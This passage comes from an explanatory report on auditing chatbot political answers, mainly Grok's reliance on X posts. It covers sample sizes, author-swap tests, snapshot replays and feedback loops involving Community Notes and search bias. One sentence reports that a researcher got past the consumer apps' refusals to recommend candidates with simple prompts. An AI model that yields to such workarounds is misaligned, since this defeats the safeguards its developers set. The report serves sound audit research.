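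The evidence about X's audience is weaker still. The 41% figure doesn't show who wrote the posts, which could have come from the candidates' own campaign accounts. The Republican turn among people who post on X also wouldn't explain any choices Grok based on a conservative voter guide, which is a website whose contents don't depend on who uses X. Anyone with Convovo's data could make a useful start by comparing answers with and without X among the search results, although Grok may be more likely to find X posts in races that differ in other ways, such as those with well-known candidates.

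In Convovo's study, every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (units of text, often parts of words) that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see or remove. Parikh called them potentially "hidden instructions", but they could equally be the descriptions a model needs in order to use the search tools. An auditor should record the number of input tokens with search on and with search off. If the extra text shrinks or disappears when search is off, the test has changed the model's instructions as well as its sources.

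OpenAI objected that the study doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, because it used a developer interface and a prompt that demanded a recommendation. Both companies' consumer apps did refuse to answer the question. Parikh said he later got around those refusals with simple prompts and received largely similar recommendations. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, didn't respond to TechCrunch in time.

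The objection about the prompt has some support. *MillStone* (2025), a study of how models respond to arguments, cites work by Röttger and colleagues showing that models' political answers can change when a forced choice becomes an open question. The sources a model uses may also change with the prompt. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, put a simple, open-ended question about each of 35 US Senate races to five models every day for the 18 days before the midterms. Grok searched for the candidates, the main issues and how to vote, and the news outlet it used most was the New York Times. Within a few weeks of that study, Grok had drawn on a conservative voter guide when Convovo demanded a name. The result of turning the feed on and off for one kind of question therefore shouldn't be applied to the other.

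### How many answers a test needs

A test that is too small will usually miss a modest effect, and its authors may then report that the feed makes no difference. The usual planning standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a difference of $d$ from a starting share of $p$, each setting needs roughly

$$n = \frac{15.7\, p\,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

answers, where 15.7 is twice the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values from the normal distribution that correspond to those two chances. The table uses a starting share of 40%.

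| Difference to detect | Answers needed per setting |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 380 |
| 5 points | about 1,500 |
| 2 points | about 9,400 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many answers. At xAI's price for X search, and with 44 posts per answer, the posts for the largest test would cost about $2,070, not including the cost of running the model. A journalist with a few dozen screenshots can detect only very large effects.

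The formula assumes that the auditor pools all the answers. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt requires fewer answers, because differences between prompts then add no noise. In Miyazaki and Hall's data, detecting a 2-point change in the LDP's share would take about 7,900 answers per version if they were pooled, but only about 2,800 if they were compared within prompts. The reduction is largest when the model almost always answers a given prompt the same way and smallest when its answers are evenly split, which may be where posts have the most influence.

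Other features of a test make the true number larger. Answers from the same day draw on the same news and many of the same posts, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand spread over a year. If $m$ answers share a day and have a correlation of $\rho$, the auditor should multiply the sample size by

$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho$$

In the Japanese study, each version gave about 1,100 answers a day. A correlation of 0.001 between answers from the same day would double the number needed, so 7,700 answers would be as informative as about 3,700 independent ones. Miyazaki and Hall found that their estimates were stable from day to day, which suggests that the correlation was small that week. It could be much larger during a week with a scandal or an attack. Testing on more days is usually better than collecting more answers per day.

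Repeating questions can't replace varying them, either. An auditor who asks ten questions 940 times each will learn a lot about those ten. To describe Grok's political answers in general, it would be better to ask several hundred questions a few times each and treat the questions as a sample.

The auditor also needs to record refusals as a third outcome for each question, because dropping them can change a party's share just because the model answers a different set of questions. Suppose a chatbot with search on picks Democrats in 30 races and Republicans in 30. With search off, it refuses to answer in 25 of the races where it had picked Republicans and keeps its other picks. The Democratic share of its picks rises from 50% to 86%, although no pick switched parties.

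### Changing only who wrote the posts

Someone who wants to know whether the audience matters needs to keep the search on and change the authors. The test uses the same topic, the same number of posts and the same question throughout, and varies only the share of posts from each group:

1. Collect several hundred posts on one topic from a short period, and infer each author's group from older posts or the accounts they follow.
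2. Build sets of 40 posts in which 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 come from group A and the rest from group B. Match the sets on date, length and type of account.
3. Turn off the model's own search and give it a substitute search tool that returns one of these sets, in random order.
4. Ask the question, then repeat with newly drawn posts each time, so that one striking post can't determine the result.
5. Have someone who doesn't know which set the model read classify the answers.

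If $s$ is group A's share of the posts, the simplest way to summarise the results is a straight line:

$$P(s) = \alpha + \beta s$$

Here $P(s)$ is the share of answers that favor group A, $\alpha$ is that share when the model reads no posts from A, and $\beta$ is how much it rises when all the posts come from A. If A's share of the posts changes from $s_1$ to $s_2$, $P$ should change by $\beta(s_2 - s_1)$.

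In the invented example at the start, group A's share of what the model read fell from 76% to 68% after some of its members stopped posting. If $\beta$ were 25 points, that drop would change the answers by 2 points. An auditor who compared the chatbot's answers before and after the drop would need about 9,400 from each period to detect the change reliably. But the auditor could estimate $\beta$ to within about 7 points from 380 answers where the model read no posts from A and 380 where it read only posts from A. That would give the effect of an 8-point change in A's share to within about 0.6 points.

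This efficiency depends on the line being straight, and the three sets in between test whether it is. A model's answers might follow whichever group wrote more of the posts. They would then stay the same as A's share fell from 76% to 68%, and change abruptly as it passed 50%. A straight line through the two extremes would show neither the flat stretch nor the jump.

An auditor also has to decide which features of the posts to match. If group A mostly supports a tariff, replacing group B's posts with A's changes the opinions the model reads, and matching the posts on opinion would remove the effect the test is meant to measure. Whether to match on facts is less clear, because group A might link to official statistics more often than B does, and the model might rely on the statistics regardless of who posted them. The auditor can run the test with and without matching on such links. The unmatched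 test predicts how a real change in the audience would affect the answers, and the difference between the two results shows how much of that effect comes from the links.

*On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) shows how easily a difference in content can be mistaken for an effect of authorship. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from search results it is given. The study measured how accurately models answered questions from documents that had been shortened or rewritten in several ways, some by other language models. The versions written by a language model seemed to have an advantage. But other versions that kept as much of the relevant material scored within 1 or 2 points of the version used for comparison, and those that did worse had left out the passages containing the answer.

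A variant of the test can check whether the model reacts to who wrote a post. The auditor keeps the text of every post the same and changes only the usernames and profile descriptions, so that each sentence appears once from an apparent Republican and once from an apparent Democrat. If the answers change, a developer could address that by hiding the author details from the model, but this would not prevent the answers from shifting when people change what they write.

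No study has run the full test on a chatbot that searches a social platform, but several laboratory studies cover parts of it. The closest is *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), which gives a model one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article on the same question. It traces each fact in the answer to its source article and checks whether the model favours the slanted facts of one side. Because the three sides are equally represented in what the model reads, any imbalance in the answer arises while the model is writing. The study attributes this risk to the model having to reduce many facts to a few, when ordinary training doesn't penalise it for taking them mostly from one side.

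A small change would turn that design into a test of the audience's effect. Instead of one article from each side, the model could receive two from the left and one from the right, then the reverse. Posts could still affect the answers differently from articles, because they are short and often angry or repetitive. Thirty posts making the same point might influence an answer more than a single article that argues it well, or the model might treat them as one argument.

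*MillStone* measures how arguments placed in a model's input affect the position it takes. According to the paper, earlier research on models' political and ethical stances hadn't measured this. *RAG Collapse* (2026) varies whether the model or someone else wrote the retrieved documents, and finds that answers collapse when the model did. These studies make it plausible that changing who wrote the retrieved text would change the answers, but they can't provide a value of $\beta$ for Grok reading posts about a tariff.

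The substitute search tool also prevents the model from looking beyond one-sided results. In normal use, a model that finds forty posts from one side can search again in different words or look for a news report. An auditor can allow for this by letting the tool accept further queries and return more posts in the same proportions, and by repeating part of the test with web search on. If $\beta$ falls sharply once the model can read the web, the feed's influence depends on how much else the chatbot reads, and the test without web search overstates the feed's effect on the answers users would see.

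## Separating a changed audience from a changed model

Switching a feed on and off shows its effect at the time of the test, but not why a chatbot answers differently a year later, when the model, its instructions, the search tool and the people posting may all have changed.

On November 4, 2025, an election day in several US states, an X account called Insider Wire posted a screenshot of Grok recommending only Democrats on a sample Virginia ballot. Other users and MRC Free Speech America got similar results. But when a writer at PJ Media, a conservative outlet, asked, Grok recommended no candidate for Virginia or New York, though it advised a yes vote on a California redistricting measure that the state's Democratic governor supported.

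Eleven months later, Grok chose the Republican in about 92% of its major-party picks in Convovo's test. Either Grok or X's users may have moved to the right, but the two tests differ in almost every way.

| | Ballot tests, November 2025 | Convovo, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Not reported | Grok 4.7 |
| What Grok received | A picture of a sample ballot | The name of one race |
| Elections | Mainly Virginia, New Jersey and New York City | 479 races for Congress and governor |
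| Repeats | One per ballot in MRC's test | Three per race |
| Sources reported | News outlets and Wikipedia | X, a conservative voter guide, Ballotpedia and others |

The 2025 results are also anecdotal. MRC named no X posts among Grok's sources, so X's users may not have influenced the Democratic picks.

### Replaying saved searches

A fair comparison changes one thing at a time. Snapshot replay makes this possible by giving a model a saved set of old search results in place of live ones. The auditor has to prepare before anything changes:

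1. Ask a fixed set of questions many times. Save every query and every post the search returned, with its text, author, date, like count and position in the results.
2. Record the exact model version and settings, and check how long the developer will keep that version available.
3. At the later date, repeat the questions with the new model and save its search results in the same way.
4. Run both models on both sets of posts through the same substitute search tool, and score the answers without knowing which combination produced them.

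When the old model reads the old posts, it should give roughly the same answers it gave live. If it doesn't, the substitute tool is distorting the results. The auditor should also give both models the date the posts were saved, because a model given today's date may dismiss old posts as out of date.

In an invented example, a chatbot's lean score is the share of its answers that favor Republicans minus the share that favor Democrats. Over a year, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.40.

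| | Old posts | New posts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| New model | 0.15 | 0.40 |

If $L$ is the score, with the model written first and the posts second, the rise of 0.30 splits into three parts:

$$\text{posts} = L(\text{old}, \text{new}) - L(\text{old}, \text{old}) = 0.15$$

$$\text{model} = L(\text{new}, \text{old}) - L(\text{old}, \text{old}) = 0.05$$

$$\text{interaction} = 0.30 - 0.15 - 0.05 = 0.10$$

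Replacing the old posts with the new ones raises the old model's score by 0.15 and the new model's by 0.25. The extra 0.10 is the interaction. An auditor should report it separately because neither the audience nor the developer is solely responsible for it.

The interaction also affects the choice of remedy. Going back to the old model would lower today's score by 0.15, and restoring the old mix of posts would lower it by 0.25. These reductions add up to more than the whole rise because either remedy would remove the interaction.

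Measuring a small interaction takes many answers, because the estimate combines the sampling errors of all four scores. With 1,000 answers per combination, each favoring one party or the other, the margin of error would be about 0.09 for the effect of the posts and for the effect of the model, and 0.12 for the interaction. In this example, only the effect of the posts would be clearly larger than chance would produce.

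### Why the posts changed

The 0.15 for the posts could have causes other than a changed audience. A war, a scandal or an assassination attempt can change what the same users post, and X may have changed its moderation or ranking.

To help separate these causes, the auditor samples the new posts so that each group has the same share as in the old set. If the old model scores 0.20 on this rebalanced set, then 0.10 of the 0.15 comes from differences between old and new posts within the same groups, and the other 0.05 comes from the changed mix of groups. Even the 0.05 could partly reflect ranking, since a search that began to favor one group would also change the mix.

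A new model may also write different queries. If each set of posts came from the corresponding model's own searches, the "posts" effect includes the change in queries. To avoid this, the auditor can have both models search on the same day and then swap their results. Both can find the same posts that day, so any difference between the two sets comes from how the models search, apart from random variation between runs.

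The new model's training data may include information that the old posts don't mention. A model trained on the result of an election may respond to a confident prediction from the week before quite differently than an older model would. This is less of a problem for questions about lasting disagreements, such as whether tariffs help workers, than for questions about a particular race.

### Missing posts and retired models

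An auditor who saved only links can't recover posts that have since disappeared, and some groups may lose more posts than others. Suppose a set of 40 posts had 20 from each of two groups, and six months later one of group A's posts and four of group B's are gone. Group A now has 54% of the remaining posts, and a replay would run on that skewed set instead of the original, evenly split one.

Old models also become unavailable. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 with a later release and found that they differed in both which users got an answer and what the answers said. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question and the first follow-up that pressed it to choose. Researchers can no longer query Grok 3, so they can't test it with today's posts. Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political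 Information* that researchers also can't find out later how a model would have answered a question that nobody asked at the time.

An auditor can best compare two models while both are available. If the auditor runs the whole question set on both in the week the new model appears, both search nearly the same posts, so any difference in their answers is mostly due to the model. An auditor can also include a model with publicly downloadable parameters, since no company can withdraw a saved copy.

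### Changes that nobody announced

A chatbot's behavior can change even when its version number stays the same. The largest early evidence comes from a study done during the 2024 US presidential election. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, questioned 12 models almost daily from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example after the statement "I am a Democrat". They collected 16 million answers, according to Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*. The study cost about $33,500, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google.

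Eight of the models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had no internet access. A model from Perplexity searched the web, as did three that the researchers built by connecting GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro to Google Search. The study didn't include Grok or any model that searched a social platform.

The questions were designed to separate changes in a model from changes in the world. For 158 of them, such as how Americans had debated healthcare before 2024, the campaign shouldn't have affected the answer. For the other 415, such as who would win, it could have. The researchers converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, $u$, and measured its distance from the average of that model's answers to the same question, $\bar{u}$:

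$$d = 1 - \frac{u \cdot \bar{u}}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert \bar{u} \rVert}$$

A distance of 0 means the two lists point in the same direction. These distances don't translate into a political lean, so the study gives no single figure for how far the answers moved.

The answers of models without internet access shifted abruptly around September 3, September 24 and October 2. OpenAI's update of GPT-4o explains the October shift, but Cen and colleagues found no clear cause for the other two. The changes were mild but persisted across many questions. On September 23, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer gave a forecast of Kamala Harris's popularity and then mentioned her "net unfavorable rating". The next day, its answer referred instead to "the challenges she faces in public perception".

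No new post or web page could have caused these shifts directly, because the models couldn't search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers shifted even though the researchers had requested a fixed, dated version, so requesting the same version isn't enough to keep a system constant. The September 3 shift affected models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so an update by one company is an unlikely explanation. The researchers' own software could also have changed, and auditors should log changes to their software as carefully as changes to the chatbot.

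The searching models often varied more than the same models without search, but this comparison is less reliable because the researchers cut off answers after 128 tokens, and many of the searching models hit that limit before getting to the point. A shift in the searching version of GPT-4o in mid-October may just reflect more unfinished answers. The researchers also recorded Google's results for the questions every day, usually the top ten, which is close to the snapshot a replay needs.

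A more recent study, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), covers the apps that the public uses. Vasilyev questioned five chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026. The chatbots scored 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the United States and also rated 15 hypothetical reforms.

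Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action on average. For every configuration except Mistral's, answers given 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than answers given a day apart. But three of the services changed abruptly during the month.

| Chatbot | When | Change in the answers | What a user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | From September 27 | Average size of scores, ignoring their sign, fell from 3.2 to 2.5 | A renamed option and, a day later, a missing one |
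| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days in September | Comments 16% longer, twice as many scores of zero | A different knowledge cutoff, if asked |
| Claude Opus 5 | Five days, September 15–21 | Scores of zero rose from under 3% to 8% or 14%, depending on the setting | Nothing |

Mistral had announced a gradual move to a new interface but hadn't documented which model the interface used. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 didn't change during the study, and Vasilyev doesn't know what caused the five unusual days. Someone who tested Opus 5 only on September 15 and in October would have seen its judgments become much firmer as the midterms approached, and might well have attributed the change to the news.

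Tests far apart in time can't rule out such episodes. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Two measurements a year apart can't show whether the models had become more likely to repeat false claims from their sources or the sources had become less reliable.

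Frequent testing makes it easier to date a change. *Changing Tunes*, a 2026 study, put 200 political questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google every week for 36 weeks. It found a small drift to the right that often coincided with new releases, which suggests that the models changed, though it doesn't rule out other causes. A coincidence with the news is harder to interpret. Metaxa and Engler's AI Watchman system repeats questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, as Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, it recorded more refusals by GPT-5 on abortion, and the rate returned to normal a week later. OpenAI may have adjusted its safeguards in response to the news, in which case a public event affected the answers, but not through search results.

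Miyazaki and Thompson's 18-day test of chatbots with search included Grok. But X's audience probably changes too slowly for such a short test to detect the change, unless many people leave at once.

### Working without snapshots

An auditor who has the old answers but no saved posts can still make part of the comparison. xAI's search tool accepts an end date, so today's Grok can answer the old questions again using only posts from before the original test. In the invented example, this would approximate the new model's score of 0.15 on the old posts. Subtracting the original score of 0.10 would put the model's effect at 0.05, and subtracting 0.15 from today's 0.40 would put the combined effect of the posts and the interaction at 0.25.

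The approximation has weaknesses beyond deleted posts. A search sorted by "Top" may rank old posts by the likes they have now. The date limit doesn't apply to thread fetches, so the auditor should discard answers that used them or check the dates of the fetched posts.

A second chatbot that reads the same feed can serve as a comparison group in the difference-in-differences method. If Grok's score rises by 0.30 and the second chatbot's by 0.15, the auditor attributes 0.15 to the new feed and the remaining 0.15 to changes in Grok. That remainder includes the interaction between the new feed and the changed model, which this method can't separate from the effect of the model change alone.

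The result depends on three assumptions:

- The second chatbot stayed the same. Any hidden update to it would count as a change in the feed.
- It finds much the same posts, which requires similar queries and the same ranking.
- It reacts to those posts as strongly as the old Grok did. If it reacted half as strongly, its score would rise by only 0.075, and the auditor would wrongly attribute 0.225 to changes in Grok.

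Few existing products meet these conditions. Nous Research's agent, for example, relies on Grok, so an update to Grok could change both chatbots at once. A downloaded model that searches X through the platform's developer interface is a safer comparison. The model will stay the same, though it may not find the same posts.

The auditor can also ask Grok the same questions with all search off. If those answers change between the two dates, the model or its instructions changed. If they don't, the auditor still can't rule out a change in how Grok searches or uses what it finds. Grok refuses many election questions without search, so this check needs questions it will answer in both settings.

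## Checking whether the chatbot's own answers feed back into the platform

Grok's public replies are themselves posts on X, so a change in its answers can alter the platform that its next answers draw on. An auditor who splits a change into the part due to the posts and the part due to the model will then get the split wrong, because last year's answers helped to produce this year's posts. Such a feedback loop could take three routes:

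- Retrieval: the bot's replies become posts that its own search can return.
- Correction: people write, check or correct differently because the bot is there.
- Audience: people who think the bot is slanted start or stop asking it, or join or leave the platform.

Researchers have found pieces of all three, but no published study has measured a complete loop on X.

### How far a loop could amplify a shift

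Suppose that group A's share of the posts Grok reads rises by 10 points, and would stay there without any feedback. Grok's answers then favour A a little more, and one of the loops turns this into a further rise in A's share. If each round returns a fraction $G$ of the total shift so far, the shift $x_n$ after $n$ rounds follows

$$x_{n+1} = 10 + G\,x_n$$

and settles at

$$10 + 10G + 10G^2 + \dots = \frac{10}{1-G}$$

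| $G$ | After one round | After three rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 8 points | 8.3 points | 8.3 points |
| 0.2 | 12 points | 12.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 0.5 | 15 points | 18.8 points | 20 points |
| 0.8 | 18 points | 29.5 points | 50 points |

The negative value describes a backlash, for example if group B's members post more because Grok's answers annoy them. At $G = 1$ or above, the shift keeps growing until group A has all the posts.

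Strong loops also take many rounds to build up. At $G = 0.8$, the shift takes ten rounds to pass 45 points. A round might take minutes if a reply is searchable at once, or months if people have to leave X first. An auditor who compared two dates three months apart could therefore miss most of a strong audience loop.

The model assumes that the original shift lasts. After a one-off burst of posts from group A, the returns would fade, from 10 points to 2 to 0.4 at $G = 0.2$. The model also assumes that $G$ stays the same in every round and for shifts of every size, that nothing else changes, and that the group's share of posts has room to grow, since a group that already supplies 76% of the posts can't gain 50 points.

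Loops that run at the same time and pace reinforce each other. One loop with $G = 0.2$ adds 2.5 points to the original 10, but three such loops together have $G = 0.6$ and add 15 points.

An auditor can estimate $G$ by separately measuring how much the posts change the answers and how much the answers change the posts. The test that swaps the posts' authors gives the first effect, $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 25 points, as in the invented example for that test, a 10-point shift in the posts changes the answers by 2.5 points. For $G$ to reach 0.2, that 2.5-point change would have to cause a further 2-point change in the posts, which would be a remarkable amount of influence for a bot with few readers.

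### When Grok finds its own replies

Grok posts enough text to make a retrieval loop possible. According to Mei and colleagues, it answered about 62% of the posts that tagged it between August and November 2025, averaging about 13,000 replies an hour, or over 300,000 a day. Grokipedia, another xAI product, has already cited posts by @grok.

Hardly anyone reads most of Grok's replies. In Bobek and colleagues' sample from spring 2025, the median reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. In Mei and colleagues' later sample, half of the replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, whereas the posts that started the same conversations had a median of 39,304. If X's "Top" ranking rewards popularity, it will rank posts like those above nearly all of Grok's replies.

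Grok's replies seem to get little engagement mostly because they come late and deep in a thread. In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) compared them with human replies in the same threads and estimated that Grok's got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. The gap in likes is small, so a ranking that chose among replies would not put Grok's far behind. But the threads in this dataset must have been unusually popular, because Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes in them, compared with 0.78 in Mei and colleagues' sample.

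A small human audience does not stop the retrieval loop, because a search can return a post that nobody has read. The "Latest" order presumably ignores likes, and fetching a thread returns the replies along with the post. Threads are probably the easiest way for Grok to retrieve its own words. About half of the interactions that Mei and colleagues collected occurred deeper in a thread than a direct reply to the opening post, and some of those threads already contained exchanges with Grok.

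Even so, the loop is probably weak. If a tenth of what Grok reads is its own earlier replies and $\beta$ is 25 points, a 10-point shift in the posts changes the answers by 2.5 points, and those answers shift what Grok reads in the next round by 0.25 points. $G$ is then 0.025, and the final shift is about 10.3 points. The loop would be stronger if the model gave its own account's posts more weight than other people's. An auditor can test for this by putting @grok's name on somebody else's post.

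Other accounts can also bring machine-written text back to Grok. Mei and colleagues saw users quote earlier Grok posts to support an argument instead of calling on Grok again, so Grok's words can return to it under a human author's name.

A mistake about the No Kings protests of October 2025 went through several such steps. An AI note writer with the alias Zesty Walnut Grackle drafted a Community Note that falsely said an MSNBC clip of the crowds in Boston was from 2017. X never approved the note for display, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post he later deleted, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* reports that Grok also repeated the wrong date, citing the unapproved note and "multiple fact-checks" that didn't exist, and corrected itself two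 days later. Removing @grok's own posts from the search would not have prevented this, because the false claim came from a different bot.

### Search systems that prefer machine-written text

The estimate of $G$ also depends on how likely a search is to return the bot's posts. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that neural search systems, the usual basis of semantic search, tend to rank text written by a language model above human text with the same meaning. They called this source bias.

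Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, showed what such a preference could do over time. They started with a collection of human-written documents and 200 questions from each of four standard question sets. Five language models, all now long out of date, answered the questions first from memory and then using documents found by a search. After each round, the researchers removed phrases that identified the answers as machine-written, added the answers to the collection and asked the same questions again, for ten rounds in all.

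At first, the machine text raised the share of questions with a correct answer among the top five results from 62.5% to 82%, using a simple keyword search on one question set. Over the following rounds, this share fell by an average of about 20% on the two question sets for which Chen and colleagues give figures, as machine-written documents displaced human-written ones. The accuracy of the final answers hardly changed.

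This design makes the loop about as strong as it could be, because each round's new documents answer exactly the questions that come next. On X, only a small part of the posts are Grok's answers to a question that someone is about to ask again. The steady accuracy isn't very reassuring, though, because these were factual questions. A question about how people feel about a tariff has no correct answer for the model to keep giving, and losing the human posts would remove the information the user wanted.

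Newer work suggests that source bias comes from training and that a company could therefore change it. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the bias in several of the systems Dai and colleagues had tested. Developers had trained all of these systems on MS MARCO, a widely used set of search queries paired with relevant passages. Xion and Nejdl therefore also tested systems at an earlier stage of training, on a mixture of human passages and versions rewritten by the model Llama 2. The table shows how often a system called Contriever ranked each version of the right passage first.

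| Test set | Training stage | Human version first | Machine version first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims | Before MS MARCO | 27.7% | 22.7% |
| Scientific claims | After MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| General questions | Before MS MARCO | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| General questions | After MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |

Contriever favoured human text until it was trained on MS MARCO. Before the same training, another system, E5, strongly favoured machine text on the scientific claims and human text on the general questions. Afterwards, it favoured machine text on both. Training on text written by a language model produced an especially clear preference for such text. A platform that trains its search on posts increasingly written by bots could therefore unintentionally strengthen the feedback loop.

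The cause is still in dispute. One explanation was that search systems favor predictable wording, which language models tend to produce. But when Xion and Nejdl measured predictability inside the search systems themselves, it matched the rankings little better than chance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) argues that the cause is the training examples, because the passages marked as relevant happen to share superficial features with machine writing, and the system learns to look for those features.

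None of these experiments used X's search. The preference is most likely to matter for Grok's semantic search, so an auditor should count @grok's posts separately in semantic and keyword results. The effect may be modest even there. If Grok wrote 5% of the visible posts on a topic and the search returned its posts at 1.3 times the rate of other posts, about the post-training ratio in the table, Grok's posts would make up 6.4% of the results.

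### Fewer corrections by people

Grok could change what its own search finds if people ask it about doubtful posts instead of writing Community Notes, because fewer posts would then carry notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) describes how notes reduce engagement with false posts and lead some users to delete them. With fewer notes, more false posts would stay up and collect more likes, and Grok's search would be more likely to return them.

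The main evidence for the first step comes from a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which the online publication Indicator summarised in early 2026. They used data from the three months before Grok began answering publicly on X in March 2025 to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. Over the next three months, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all declined by statistically significant amounts. Indicator doesn't give the size of the declines.

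A trend projected from only three months of data is unreliable. If contributors went from 1,000 notes a day to 1,200 during those months and then stayed at 1,200, the projection would reach 1,400 after three more months. The analyst would then report a loss of 200 notes a day, even though contributors were writing as many as before. The baseline months also included a presidential inauguration, which may have raised political posting and therefore the demand for notes. A statistically significant departure from the trend is good evidence of a change, but only weak evidence that Grok caused it.

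Other accounts of the same period only partly match the drop that Zhou and Hou found. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes ratings and active contributors on X as relatively flat over the two years to November 2025. Both could still have risen before March and fallen afterwards. A co-author of the study on threats to Community Notes wrote in Indicator that contributors might be showing signs of fatigue, which would be unsurprising when about 90% of notes never appear. Grok could speed up such a decline without having started it. AI note writers can't explain the drop, because X didn't admit them until July 2025.

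Bobek and colleagues looked for the effect on individual posts. Among 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about, they tested whether those with more questions later got more or fewer note requests and displayed notes, after controlling for likes, replies, topic and other features. They found no significant difference in either. This doesn't refute Zhou and Hou, because the sample didn't include any posts that users hadn't asked Grok about. Comparing posts also can't detect the effect of a contributor who stops writing notes altogether, since that would reduce the number of notes on all posts alike.

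Even a large fall in notes would have a limited effect on what Grok reads. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only 3.3% of the posts that people questioned, so losing half of those notes would affect fewer than 2% of the posts.

AI accounts write a growing share of the remaining notes. CJR found that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes visible each day in autumn 2025. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator. People still rate these notes before X displays them, a check that Grok's replies don't get. But if several of the AI note writers relied on the same model or sources as Grok, the same error could appear in both the notes and Grok's replies, and each would seem to confirm the other.

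Grok might also change what people write by changing what they believe. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. But a typical reply on X reaches a few dozen people, and the experiment didn't test whether participants who changed their minds posted differently afterwards.

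### Who asks Grok

The audience loop has the clearest evidence of people sorting themselves by party. Renault and colleagues collected English-language fact-check requests that users sent to Grok and Perplexity's bot on X from February to September 2025. Wack and Warren cite their total as 1,555,275, while the abstract that Rand posted in February 2026 gives 1,671,841. Grok's requesters leaned Republican and Perplexity's leaned Democratic. Both bots answered on X, so the platform's overall user base can't explain the difference.

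The experiment suggests that a chatbot's reputation affects how people respond to its fact-checks. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that people's party preferences may influence the corrections they get from chatbots, since they can choose which one to ask.

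A user who tags Grok in a thread also chooses what it reads, because the tag gives it the posts above. The user's party may matter less here than it seems to. Renault and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans alike were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, so a change in who asks need not change the posts very much. They also counted fact-check requests as only 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and people who ask Grok for a joke or a football prediction may have different politics.

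Republicans' greater use of Grok doesn't mean they agree with it. Mei and colleagues grouped the people who tagged Grok by their profile descriptions, and "Patriotism and Conservatism" was one of the three largest groups. Its members asked Grok to back them up in 30.5% of their interactions, compared with 19.4% for all users. But they also argued with it more, in 16.9% of interactions compared with 12.2%. Some users accused Grok of serving left-wing ideology and others accused it of serving Musk. If the users who argue with Grok most also keep using it, a slant in its answers won't necessarily drive away the people it offends.

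It is also unclear how many people use Grok more than once. Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8% of users asked Grok only once, and describe its adoption as widespread but shallow. However, they worked from a random sample of Grok's replies, which makes frequent users look like occasional ones. If a sample included 5% of all replies, a user who had received ten replies and appeared in the sample would appear exactly once 79% of the time. The true share of one-time users is therefore probably lower, perhaps much lower.

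None of these studies followed users to find out whether Grok's answers affect who stays on X. The best-documented change is the swing toward Republican posters that Törnberg measured between 2020 and 2024. Grok can't have caused much of that swing, because it only began replying publicly in March 2025.

### Looking for a loop

An auditor can test the retrieval loop by taking the bot's posts out of the search results. The cleanest way is a snapshot replay that gives the model three versions of the saved results, including the fetched threads. One is complete, another leaves out everything @grok wrote, and the last also leaves out posts that quote or closely copy it. The next posts in the ranking should fill the gaps so that the model always reads the same number of posts. If the answers change when @grok's posts are removed, the model is responding to its own earlier words. Any further change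 in the last version comes from people who repeated those words.

This shows only the latest round, since the remaining human posts may already reflect months of Grok's answers. To estimate $G$ for this loop directly, the auditor can adapt Chen and colleagues' simulation:

1. Take a saved set of posts and make a second version in which group A's share is 10 points higher.
2. Ask the same questions of both, and add the answers to each set as new posts, in the proportion that @grok's posts have in real search results.
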